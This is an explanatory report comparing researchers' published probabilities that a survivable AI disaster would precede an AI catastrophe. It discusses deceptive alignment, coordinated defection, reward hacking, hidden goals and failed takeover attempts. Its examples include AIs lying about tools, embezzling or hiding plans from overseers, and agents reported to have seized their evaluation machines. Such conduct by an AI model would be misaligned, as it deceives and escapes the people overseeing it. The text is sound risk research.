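# Published Estimates of Whether a Visible AI Disaster Would Come Before a Catastrophe

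## What these probabilities measure

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what would happen before a catastrophe. Some expect a smaller disaster first, bad enough for everyone to notice but limited enough to survive, while others expect little or no warning. Since 2020, several of them have published probabilities, which range from a few per cent to more than 90 per cent. These differ partly because the researchers disagree about AI and partly because they are estimating different things, so two people with identical beliefs can publish very different figures.

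### The terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The wording derives from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) counts both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and a permanent, drastic loss of its prospects. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. These definitions depend mainly on permanence. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only total extinction would end human history. As Sienicki and Sienicki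 (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a disaster can therefore kill billions without causing extinction.

An AI takeover is a narrower event in which AI systems permanently take control of the future away from humans, possibly without killing anyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, treats the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as one step of its argument and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe as another. Some estimates count only extinction. The outcome to forecast in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, was a world population below 5,000 at some point before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause, so a takeover that left billions of people alive would not count.

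Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A visible disaster is serious harm that people survive and recognise as caused by AI. A warning shot is a visible failure of AI that comes before a catastrophe and could alert people to the danger.

Sources define "warning shot" very differently. Carlsmith counts any misaligned bid for power that people notice and correct in a comparatively weak system, even one that researchers deliberately provoke in a contained test, so a warning shot need not harm anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build AI with human-level general ability, uses the term only for a limited disaster like Chernobyl. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, requires the event to make a substantial fraction of the people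 who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried. The strictest definition is in the *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, which requires a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by raising concern. Under that definition, a catastrophe that raised no concern would not count, so the probability of a warning shot combines the probability of a disaster with the probability of a sensible response.

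The order of events determines which plans can work. If a survivable disaster will probably come first, people can draft laws and safety rules now and expect a more willing audience later, and researchers will have a real failure to study. If none is coming, every precaution has to be in place before anyone has seen the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cautiously plans for the second case. It argues that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, and accepts that this means preparing before the evidence is clear.

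### What an estimate has to fix

The claim "there is a 60% chance of a warning shot" has a definite meaning only if it specifies how large the harm must be, what must cause it, whether people must recognise the cause, how long before the catastrophe it must occur, and which set of futures the 60% is a fraction of.

These probabilities depend most obviously on how severe an event must be to count. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) gives separate draft definitions for an AI incident, a serious incident and a disaster, and distinguishes all three from hazards, where the harm is only potential. Even an incident can be fairly minor, since OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists breaches of intellectual property law among the qualifying harms, alongside injury and disruption of critical infrastructure. At least one such incident is almost certain, and the probability falls as the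 required severity rises. It also matters whether the harm must be actual, because an AI caught trying to break out of a test environment could meet Carlsmith's definition of a warning shot without being a disaster.

Forecasting studies need stricter definitions, because someone must eventually decide whether the event happened. McCaslin and colleagues gave forecasters two events under the label "warning shot". In the first, developers try to disable or destroy an AI by 2050, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has sought power by means such as hacking or manipulating people. In the second, AI systems strip people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Neither event requires any deaths, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally likely.

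Shah and colleagues divide the causes of AI harm into four areas. In misuse, a person directs the AI to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the AI did not foresee. In their example, a system running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the way many people, firms and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. The areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a human criminal.

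Other things being equal, an estimate that counts all of these causes cannot be lower than one that counts only misalignment. It is also less useful to people worried about takeover, because a successful terrorist attack using an obedient AI would show how much damage AI can do but little about whether AI systems pursue goals of their own.

For an AI disaster to be visible, someone has to trace the harm to AI. Investigators might instead blame old equipment. People can also recognize that an AI system caused the harm but misunderstand why. Carlsmith worries that they will attribute early misbehaviour to a lack of intelligence, which would suggest that more capable models won't have the problem, when the cause is the systems' goals. Recognizing AI's role is a weaker condition than the change of mind that Kokotajlo requires, so an estimate that requires both should be lower than one that requires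 only recognition.

Published estimates often omit how long before the catastrophe the visible disaster would come. A disaster one week before a takeover would count as coming first but would help almost nobody. Carlsmith prefers early warning shots to late ones because weaker systems are easier to control and because research and policy need time to absorb the evidence, although he grants that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick.

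The end point of that interval can be uncertain too. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves asks whether to define such a catastrophe by how things finally turn out or by the prospects at the time. If it is defined by prospects, it happens when recovery is no longer a realistic hope, perhaps years before anyone dies. A disaster after that point but before the visible end would look like a warning, but the catastrophe would already have happened.

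### Three denominators

These probabilities are degrees of belief, because nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes. An author who says 50% is weighing imagined futures by how plausible they seem. The remaining question is which futures to include, and there are three common ways of choosing them.

The widest of these probabilities covers all futures, including those in which researchers solve alignment in time, alignment was never a problem, or AI progress stalls. Many of these futures contain no AI disaster because AI poses no danger in them, which lowers the percentage.

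Another option is to consider only the futures that end in catastrophe and estimate what share of them had a visible disaster first. This comes closest to the everyday question "would we get a warning?" But if warnings help people avoid catastrophe, this method leaves out the futures in which a warning worked, so futures with no warning are over-represented.

The remaining option is to count only the futures in which the alignment problem is still unsolved when AI becomes able to do the harm in question. This excludes futures with no danger but includes those in which people recover, so it comes closer to describing how a dangerous AI would behave. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, based his own estimates on a set like this.

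In a hypothetical example, someone imagines 100 equally likely futures. A visible disaster occurs in 50 of them, and catastrophe follows in 10 of those 50 (20%). Catastrophe also occurs in 20 of the 50 futures without a visible disaster (40%).

| Illustrative futures | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No visible disaster | 20 | 30 | 50 |
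| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The chance of a visible disaster is 50% across all futures and 33% (10 in 30) across catastrophic futures. Calculating the remaining figure requires one more assumption, that in 20 of the 30 futures with neither disaster nor catastrophe, researchers solved alignment early or there was nothing to solve. The other 80 futures include all 50 with a disaster, so the chance of a disaster while the problem is unsolved is 50 in 80, or about 63%.

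One person with one set of beliefs could truthfully publish 33%, 50% or 63%. Someone who reads "a disaster and then a catastrophe" literally could also arrive at 10%, because both happen in 10 of the 100 futures.

Converting one figure into another takes more than the figure itself. The share of catastrophic futures that had a disaster equals the overall chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a disaster, and divided by the overall chance of catastrophe:

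P(disaster | catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(catastrophe | disaster) ÷ P(catastrophe)

In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.33. Many authors publish only one of the three inputs, so converting their estimates means guessing the other two. The total probability of catastrophe also has to include both the catastrophes that follow a visible disaster and those that don't. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about civilisation-scale disasters, a higher bar than most warning shots. They argue that total existential risk is the risk that passes through such a disaster plus the risk that does not, and that the second part can't be left out without an argument that it is zero. Their candidate for this second part is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions one at a time until they can no longer take them back. In the example, the second part is the larger one, with 20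 of the 30 futures that end in catastrophe.

### A disaster as evidence and as a cause

In the example, catastrophe is half as likely after a disaster as without one. The arithmetic doesn't require this, and a reasonable person could think catastrophe is more likely after a disaster.

An AI disaster is evidence that the world is more dangerous than it seemed. If an AI system has done serious damage in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, then systems that capable exist and the methods used to align them have failed at least once. Carlsmith regards even harmless early failures as important evidence of this kind.

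A disaster can also make a later catastrophe less likely, because it may frighten governments into regulation, persuade a laboratory to delay a release, or move talent and money into safety research. These responses lower the probability of catastrophe given a disaster, while the evidence the disaster provides about the risk raises that probability. Which effect is larger depends on how much the observer already knew and how well people respond.

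The evidence effect can outweigh caution even when the caution is real and strong. Suppose there are another 100 invented futures. Alignment is hard in 50 of them and easy in 50, and catastrophe happens only where it is hard. Disasters strike 40 of the hard futures and 10 of the easy ones. In a hard future with no disaster, the chance of catastrophe is 60%; after a disaster, caution halves it to 30%. Catastrophe therefore happens in 12 of the 50 futures with a disaster (24%) and 6 of the 50 without one (12%). It is twice as common in the futures with a disaster, even though disasters halved the risk in the hard futures where they occurred. Of the 18 catastrophic futures, 12 (67%) had a disaster first, up from 33% in the earlier example, while the share of all futures with a disaster is still 50%.

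When a forecaster says that extinction is more likely if a warning shot occurs, the forecast may only reflect what the event would reveal about the risk, not a belief that warning shots make things worse. In forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from experts worried about AI, one kind of event raised the estimated probability of extinction and a deadlier kind lowered it.

A warning shot may not lead to effective caution. Carlsmith notes that developers who penalise a system's lies may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models rivals racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, where an AI disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. Each racer compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following, so the harm from a disaster cancels out. In this model, a warning shot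 that convinces everyone that disaster would be worse than they thought barely changes the pressure to deploy first, and it speeds up the race if the racers rate themselves highly enough relative to their rivals.

The result depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. The paper allows that a warning shot severe enough to bring in outside rules, such as legal liability for the harm or an obligation to share the winnings, would change the payoffs and so could slow the race.

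## Researchers who expect visible disasters first: Christiano, Shah and Lifland

Some of the earliest published figures came from a question that Kokotajlo posted on 26 March 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. He asked which warning shots people found plausible. His own example was an AI about as capable as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea before people stop it. He doubted that anything like this would happen, because he thought few AI systems would be capable enough to scare people but too weak to succeed.

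The discussion produced three estimates, between 2% and 20%, which make sense only with the definition Kokotajlo was using. His first version required only that the people who matter become substantially more worried, and one respondent noticed that a really good book about AI safety could satisfy it. Kokotajlo later specified that the event had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who, at the time, were sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI.

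One respondent suggested that some AI systems might defeat themselves. An AI that didn't understand that it runs on a physical machine might try to seize power without making backups, or wreck the data centre that keeps it running. Another might fight past its operators to control its own reward signal and then sit idle, which researchers call wireheading. Either system could do a lot of damage without taking over. Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that something like this would happen and also count as a warning shot, which required persuading half the sceptics. The respondent answered 2–10%, "definitely not likely". That estimate covers only this unusual type of failure. Kokotajlo pointed out that such an AI might disable itself before it frightened anyone.

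Kokotajlo's own best candidate was an AI that attempts escape and conquest despite expecting only a 1% chance of success, because it has little to gain from waiting. It gets part of the way and fails. He put the probability of this at about 5%. Another respondent suggested an AI that cares only about the next hour and wants its own computer case damaged, so it hacks a nuclear weapon and aims it at itself because any cleverer plan would take too long. This respondent gave reasons but no probability.

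Paul Christiano probably made the fullest objection. He was then a researcher at OpenAI and had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made modern chatbots possible. He thought that requiring a warning shot to change half of the sceptics' minds set a very high bar. He wrote that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about existential risk from pandemics, and that by this standard there would probably never be another warning shot for any existential risk.

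By a more ordinary standard, he expected that many AI systems would "fail at large scales in ways that seem like 'malice'" and then try to hide it. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. Such events would be rare relative to the amount of AI in use, but occasionally one would blow up publicly, and most people would see that there was a serious problem. He also questioned the narrow range, which he found plausible if the AI has to take over a country but implausible if it only has to kill plenty of people or badly scare those who hear about it.

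He gave a probability for only one scenario, in which every AI system wants to take over the world, so the only frightening thing anyone ever sees is a failed takeover attempt. He called this unlikely and put it at "maybe 10-20%?"

The 10–20% figure is the chance that AI systems have such uniform motives that no lesser misbehaviour appears. It is easy to misread as the chance of a failed takeover or of getting no warning. The remaining 80–90% is not the chance of a visible disaster, because it includes futures in which AI systems behave well. He never put a probability on the embezzlement and desertion he expected.

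He thought AI systems were much more likely to have varied motives than uniform ones. He expected people to notice the earlier failures and gradually stamp them out, leaving only the systems that are patient and treacherous. This resembles Carlsmith's worry that punishing lies teaches a system to avoid only the lies people can catch. Whether the earlier failures count as a warning depends on how far people generalise from them. Someone who has fixed a hundred embezzling AIs might conclude that they are dangerous when nobody is watching, or that engineers have got good at fixing AI systems. So someone can expect many visible failures and still expect no direct warning of the kind of failure that would end in takeover.

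Kokotajlo agreed that they disagreed mostly about how many sceptics an event had to persuade. If it had to persuade only 10%, he wrote, small incidents of the sort they had discussed became much more plausible. At 50%, an attempt to take over the world was almost necessary, because sceptics could dismiss an embezzling AI as an isolated case and point out that most systems still behaved as intended. He also conceded that his definition unfairly counted only single events. A series of minor incidents that gradually convinced most sceptics would be just as good, and was much more likely.

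Their disagreement about COVID-19 shows how hard it is to judge whether an event has met such a bar. Kokotajlo thought it was too early to tell, and predicted that if the disease killed millions, the incompetence behind those deaths would be obvious enough to persuade most people to support more funding for pandemic preparedness. The disease did kill millions. Two years later, Christiano wrote that in 2019 he had thought there was a 50-50 chance that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes, and that COVID had made him less confident.

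### What Christiano has said since

That remark comes from *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who was much more pessimistic about alignment. Yudkowsky had argued that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI is capable of taking over if its goals are wrong. Christiano agreed, but he rejected the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated the two claims. Christiano pointed out that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures and could test methods on them, as engineers do in other fields.

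Yudkowsky also imagined AI systems that conceal their abilities while they wait for a chance to cause trouble. Christiano thought that training would work against this, because developers constantly adjust AI systems to do impressive things, and a system that held back would lose out to one that did not. He expected people to see AI systems do something slightly less impressive before any AI could design molecular machines. Even if an AI's abilities do not come as a surprise, it could still hide its goals.

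He was more doubtful about public warnings than he had been in the 2020 reply. He thought AI systems capable of catastrophe could plausibly exist soon, and that a strong consensus about the danger would probably not form until the yearly risk was already substantial. He also thought there would not necessarily be a "fire alarm", and that there was a good chance the catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup that people had little opportunity to resist.

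Part of his reason was that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary business would not force them to solve it. In his 2020 reply, he had expected many people to work on AI misbehaviour precisely because they wanted AI to be useful. The two positions can fit together if commercial pressure fixes the failures that annoy customers but not those in which an AI waits before misbehaving. But the 2022 post gives no probability for a visible disaster, and a reader who knew only that post would not guess that he expected such disasters to come first.

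Christiano did give a figure that year, in a written discussion on 11 December with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety organisation. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought researchers would get little useful feedback before it was too late. Christiano disagreed and distinguished two problems. The first was reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. He thought researchers could almost certainly study this in the laboratory in advance and measure whether their remedies worked. The second was strategic deception, which the two men called deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study this in advance in the same way, if it turned out to be a problem at all.

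The experiment he had in mind works roughly as follows. Researchers train an AI in a setting where it can cheat, but an overseer corrects it whenever it does. They make the AI more capable until it could disable the overseer and get away with it. If it then does so without ever having tried a smaller cheat, they have seen it go straight from good behaviour to a coup.

Christiano thought that leading AI companies would find such a result compelling. He said he expected warning shots such as failed coup attempts. He also said the usual objection to slowing down was that existing AI systems posed very little risk, which he thought was true at the time. The experiment would remove that objection. It would also be evidence against relying on accidents for warning, because it would show that a system may give no sign of trouble outside the laboratory until it can win.

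Christiano listed several ways this could fail. People might accept the result but find the problem hard to fix, and delay only a little. Deception might emerge in real systems without ever appearing in an experiment. Or training with human evaluators might produce a system that behaves well under overseers of human ability and fails only when it has become more capable than the people overseeing it. If the risk looked significant but subtle, he expected developers to delay by three to six months. In his median version of a future that goes badly, he expected a delay of one to two years. Alfour agreed with those figures but doubted that warning shots would be as valuable as Christiano hoped. He thought laboratory misbehaviour would not be compelling and a real AI would not misbehave until it believed it had enough power to succeed.

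The "more than 50%" is a probability that researchers can reproduce a type of misbehaviour in time to study it. Such a demonstration would meet Carlsmith's definition of a warning shot without being a visible disaster. Christiano also agreed that he expected failed coup attempts, which is closer to the subject of this report, but he gave no probability for them.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose safety committee oversees OpenAI's practices, appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September, he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026). He called these subjective beliefs, meant to convey roughly how big he thought the problem was.

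Christiano's estimates are for AI takeover and don't include a probability that a smaller disaster would come first. Calculating what share of takeovers would follow a visible disaster requires three inputs, and he has published only one of them, the probability of takeover.

His explanation for the figures does mention earlier failures. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. He wrote that it had long seemed possible in theory that this training could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. Public evidence from recent incidents suggested to him that this was no longer just a theoretical possibility.

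Christiano sounded more alarmed in November, when Patel (2026) asked him in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* how likely a takeover was within the next year. He answered "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that significantly slowed them down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the first answer as a point estimate, which is firmer than what Christiano said. The 4% he gave in September is arguably also "more like" 10% than 1%, since it is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

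His other remarks suggest that he had still raised his estimate. In a lecture series in Toronto on 9 and 10 November, he described a takeover as a high risk within three years. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he also said that he now put the chance of a sustained acceleration of AI progress at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, based on data he had little confidence in. In the transcript *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he compared the chance of takeover to a coin flip if the industry built AI as quickly and easily as it could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, because he did not expect the industry to go that fast.

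One November figure comes close to an estimate of the chance of a visible disaster. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" to the possibility that, within a year, AI misalignment stops his listeners from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of "collateral damage". Death and enslavement describe a takeover or something as bad, but collateral damage could describe a disaster that most people survive.

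If the chance of takeover in the same period is about 10%, the implied chance of serious disruption without a takeover is also roughly 10%. This estimate is fragile, because it would be 16% using September's 4% for takeover, and some of the disruption might be the early part of a takeover that finishes after the year ends. It also excludes disasters that are serious locally but do not disrupt the lives of people in the audience. Still, the calculation shows that by November 2026 Christiano gave real weight to large-scale harm short of a takeover, and considered it about as likely within the year as a takeover.

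Christiano had also begun to describe events that had already happened as the smaller failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. In his lectures, Christiano argued that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He said the main differences were that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and did not aim for complete control. In his view, the field had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something really bad.

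*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's detailed commentary, reports Christiano's view that if a much later and more capable model such as "GPT-10" did what the agents did in July, humanity might struggle to recover. The blogger broadly takes the danger seriously but lists ways such an incident might stop short of catastrophe, including an AI that secures its reward and then loses interest in controlling anything else. The respondent who gave 2–10% in 2020 had suggested almost the same thing. If Christiano is right, a small incident and a takeover can begin in the same way and differ in how capable the AI is, so a warning shot depends on the failure happening before AI is capable enough to take over.

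Faster AI progress also leaves less time for the gradual stamping out of failures described in the 2020 reply. thezvi quotes Christiano as saying that the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it has. He told Patel that existing risk assessment and governance were probably too immature to detect problems as they began. He has not said how much either point lowers his expectation of a warning.

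His use of the term has also broadened. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he described the surge of AI results in mathematics during October 2026 as, for many people, "an extremely alarming warning shot". The results harmed nobody, but were a warning about how fast AI can improve at a task. If they count as a warning shot, the probability of one is 100% even without a disaster.

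### Shah's four grades

The 2020 disagreement about the bar could be resolved by giving a separate probability for each size of event. Rohin Shah did this later that year, in a forum argument about a claim by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Hubinger expected that, in the case of strategic deception, there would by default be no warning shot. Shah's opponent thought this plausible even if AI abilities improved without a discontinuity, but Shah did not. After several rounds in which they seemed to be talking past each other, the opponent suggested that they list warning shots from very minor to very major and assign probabilities to them.

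Shah's lowest grade covered failures that had already happened and that people had dismissed. In one experiment, a robot hand had learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, would answer nonsense questions as if they were sensible, although with a better prompt it could identify them as nonsense. Failures in the four higher grades had not happened yet.

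| Grade of warning shot | Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: some actual damage, mostly bad publicity and lost trust | An assistant prefers arranging meetings by email and falsely claims not to know how to use a scheduling tool; a cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its user would disapprove | 95% |
| Moderate: comparable to acts the law punishes | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money or knowingly runs a Ponzi scheme; an AI helps minors find online shops selling drugs and alcohol | 90% |
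| Major: lots of damage and huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from everyone because it knows they would stop it; an AI captures a rival firm's employees and tortures them for corporate secrets | 60% |
| "Strong": an AI tries to take over the world and fails | None | 20% |

The 60% figure best matches a visible disaster. Shah admitted that his examples at that grade felt somewhat implausible, and attributed this to not knowing the best ways to achieve goals without moral scruples. In both examples the AI deliberately does something its designers would oppose, so the figure leaves out disasters caused by honest mistakes or by people using an obedient AI as a weapon.

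He attached two conditions. He assumed no discontinuity, since a sudden jump in ability could take AI past the stage at which it would fail visibly, and the two of them already agreed about that case. He also counted only futures in which the problem is still unsolved when, for each grade, AI systems capable of deliberately causing damage of that size are doing a significant amount of work.

Shah called this a "weird operation". He chose it because counting all futures, or only those that end in existential catastrophe, would have lowered his numbers.

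The second condition changes from one grade to the next. AI systems will be capable of embezzlement before they are capable of attempting to take over the world, so researchers will have had longer to solve the problem by the time a takeover attempt is possible. The 20% and the 60% are therefore shares of different sets of futures, and subtracting one from the other does not give the chance of a major disaster without a takeover attempt.

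The conditions also mean that none of these figures is the overall chance of the event. For illustration, there might be a 50% chance that AI develops without a discontinuity and that the problem is still unsolved when AI systems become able to cause major damage. Shah's 60% would then contribute 30 percentage points to the overall chance of such a disaster. If the conditions for his 20% estimate of a takeover attempt have a 40% chance of being met, that estimate contributes 8 points. Shah did not estimate how likely his conditions were, so calculating overall probabilities from the table requires guesses like these.

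Kokotajlo gave 5% for a failed attempt at conquest, a quarter of Shah's 20%, but a similar guess makes their disagreement smaller than it looks. Kokotajlo set no such conditions, and he wanted an event that would change half the sceptics' minds. With the invented numbers above, Shah's figure falls to 8%, and a few of those attempts would presumably end too quickly or too quietly to persuade that many people. The remaining difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

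Shah argued for expecting warnings by analogy with people. Some humans deceive others and they often get caught, so everyone knows that deception happens. He thought AI systems would give us similar evidence unless their abilities jumped discontinuously, and he saw no other good argument against expecting warning shots. The analogy supports the lower grades best, since people often catch small frauds. It supports the top grade much less, because someone with a real chance of seizing a country has good reason to wait, and a capable AI might reason the same way.

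He explained the 20% by writing that a failed takeover seemed unlikely but that he couldn't rule it out, and that predicting the future is hard enough that one should not assign an extreme value. The 20% is mainly a precaution against overconfidence, so it is less informative than his 95% and 90% estimates, for which he had something definite in mind.

He thought it plausible that several AI systems would try to seize the world and that other AI systems would stop some of them. He also did not count these failed takeovers as warning shots, because by then humans would have lost meaningful control and could not use the warning. Counting them would raise the estimate above 20%.

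The person arguing with Shah said Christiano seemed to expect these "strong" warning shots, but allowed that he might have misunderstood Christiano. Christiano's answer to Alfour two years later suggests that this reading was roughly right. Shah expected major incidents but doubted there would be failed attempts to take over the world, so the two researchers most associated with expecting warnings differ about the most dramatic kind.

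The cautious planning in Shah's 2025 DeepMind paper is consistent with all of his 2020 estimates and does not depend on a major incident occurring. Even within the futures he selected, his 60% estimate leaves a 40% chance of no major incident, and a developer who waited for one would be unprepared in those cases.

### Lifland's 75%

In a 2022 comment, a writer who was probably the forecaster Eli Lifland, and is called Lifland below, estimated the chance that one or more warning shots would lead to a flourishing future if the world were otherwise heading for doom. Lifland split the question into four steps and multiplied their probabilities.

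| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People working on alignment, or in the effective altruism movement, have a good plan for reacting to it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan, once carried out, tips the balance from doom to a flourishing future | 5% |
| All four | 0.66% |

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Their product is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05, or about 0.66%. Lifland thought this might sound low but was pretty high for something that could make a difference to the risk from AI.

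The last three steps concern the human response, so they do not belong in a comparison of how likely warning shots are. Quoting the 0.66% as Lifland's chance of a warning shot would understate it by a factor of more than a hundred. His uncertainty about whether a warning shot would occur had little effect on his final answer. If one were certain, the product would rise only to about 0.88%, whereas doubling the last factor from 5% to 10% would raise it to about 1.3%. Lifland described that factor as a quick gut-level guess, based on his view that AI risk is hard to change at all, though he thought a warning shot might make fairly drastic action possible.

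Christiano expected a relatively slow takeoff. Lifland's view was closer to the faster one that Kokotajlo held, yet he still gave 75%. He guessed that there would be some significant warning shots even in Kokotajlo's version of the future, with less time to react to them. The shorter interval affects the later factors, which are whether people have a plan ready and the influence to use it.

Lifland set no severity bar. He had recently come to think that a warning shot need not accurately represent what alignment researchers fear most. If people had a plan ready for anything that made the public scared of AI, an event with a different cause might serve just as well. This broad standard could include a terrorist attack using an obedient AI, which Shah's examples would not, and it doesn't require half the sceptics to change their minds. Lifland's figure falls between Shah's 90% for acts comparable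 to crimes and 60% for major damage, but their estimates cover different events.

Shah's and Lifland's estimates also cover different futures. Shah's covers only futures in which the problem is unsolved when AI becomes capable of the damage. Lifland's question assumes a future that ends in doom unless a warning shot prevents it, which excludes futures in which people would have been safe without one.

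That makes his figure unusually easy to convert into the share of catastrophes that come after a warning. Out of 10,000 futures that fit his assumption, 7,500 have a warning shot, and the warning prevents doom in about 66 of those. The other 9,934 end in catastrophe, and 7,434 of them, or about 75%, had a warning shot first. The conversion barely changes the figure because Lifland thought warnings would so rarely prevent doom. With the same 75% chance of a warning shot but a 50% chance that it prevents doom, only 60% of catastrophes would come after a warning.

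Lifland wrote the comment quickly and called the numbers very rough. But he made the forecast before reading anyone else's, at another participant's request, to avoid anchoring. His 75% is therefore a separate opinion, although he had clearly read Christiano and Kokotajlo on takeoff and knew roughly what each believed.

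## Researchers who expect little or no warning: Hubinger, Kokotajlo and MIRI authors

An AI that wants power and understands its own situation has good reason to behave well until it expects to succeed in taking it, because a failed attempt would expose it and lead its developers to shut it down or retrain it. This is the main argument for low estimates, and it implies that the most dangerous AI systems are the least likely to give a warning. The researchers who make this argument mostly don't give numbers, and several expect smaller disasters.

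### Hubinger's default

Shah's graded probabilities came from an argument about Hubinger's 2020 forum post, *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. Hubinger expected the leading AI systems to be much alike. Training the first advanced system would cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies, and rivals would imitate a method that had already worked. If that first system was deceptive and nobody noticed during training, systems with the same hidden aims would spread around the world.

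A deceptive AI that is unsure of its strength might still act too early if it could lose its chance by waiting. Its developers might replace it, or another deceptive AI with different aims might move first. Hubinger thought these pressures would mostly disappear if all the systems wanted the same thing and could coordinate. They could then wait for the best moment and defect together, and people would be much less likely to recover.

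"In the case of deception", he wrote, "my expectation is that we won't get a warning shot at all". He gave no probability for this or for deception itself, so his view can't be turned into an overall chance of a warning shot.

Shah listed five ways in which people might get a warning anyway.

| Possible source of a warning | Hubinger's reply |
|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that a more capable one built the same way would deceive people | This doesn't demonstrate a deceptive AI |
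| A misaligned but incompetent AI carries out a deceptive plan, and people catch it | Less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to mess up |
| A competent AI expects its developers to replace it and tries a plan it knows will probably fail | Less likely, because its replacement would probably be deceptive too, with similar goals |
| A person convincingly demonstrates that an AI is misaligned | The AI has done no harm, so this isn't a warning shot |
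| Another AI convincingly demonstrates it | None needed, since Shah agreed that similar systems make this less likely |

Hubinger defined a warning shot narrowly, as obvious, real-world harm from an AI that developers had already released. He assumed that if a model was deceptive but bad at hiding it, its developers would find out during training and not release it. He accepted that similarity between systems doesn't change the chance of such a discovery, but he thought the discovery would be worth less than a real-world failure, just as studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory differs from having Chernobyl as an example. Under Carlsmith's broader definition, Hubinger's argument is compatible with many warning shots.

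The other disagreement is about whether deceptive systems could hide their deception. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI capable of deception could also hide it. Much of the probability he gave to a warning came from cases where AI systems try to deceive people and get caught. Hubinger's argument depends on systems gaining the ability to hide deception early, before a deceptive system reaches the public.

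Hubinger's argument also depends on successive systems sharing goals, which Shah questioned. The EA Forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that current AI development has weakened the older no-warning view, which it associates especially with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Because companies often retrain and replace their models, a model that expects to lose its present values before it is strong enough to take over might make a clumsy attempt while it can. The model would lose little by waiting if Hubinger is right that its replacement would have much the same goals, but it could lose everything if each round of training produces somewhat different ones.

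### Kokotajlo's narrow range and the mutiny

Kokotajlo had argued earlier in 2020 that the range of ability between "too stupid to do significant damage" and "too smart to fail at takeover" is very narrow. He added that a system inside the range would probably realise this and wait. Because this second step doesn't depend on speed, there might be no failed takeover attempt even if AI took years to cross the range.

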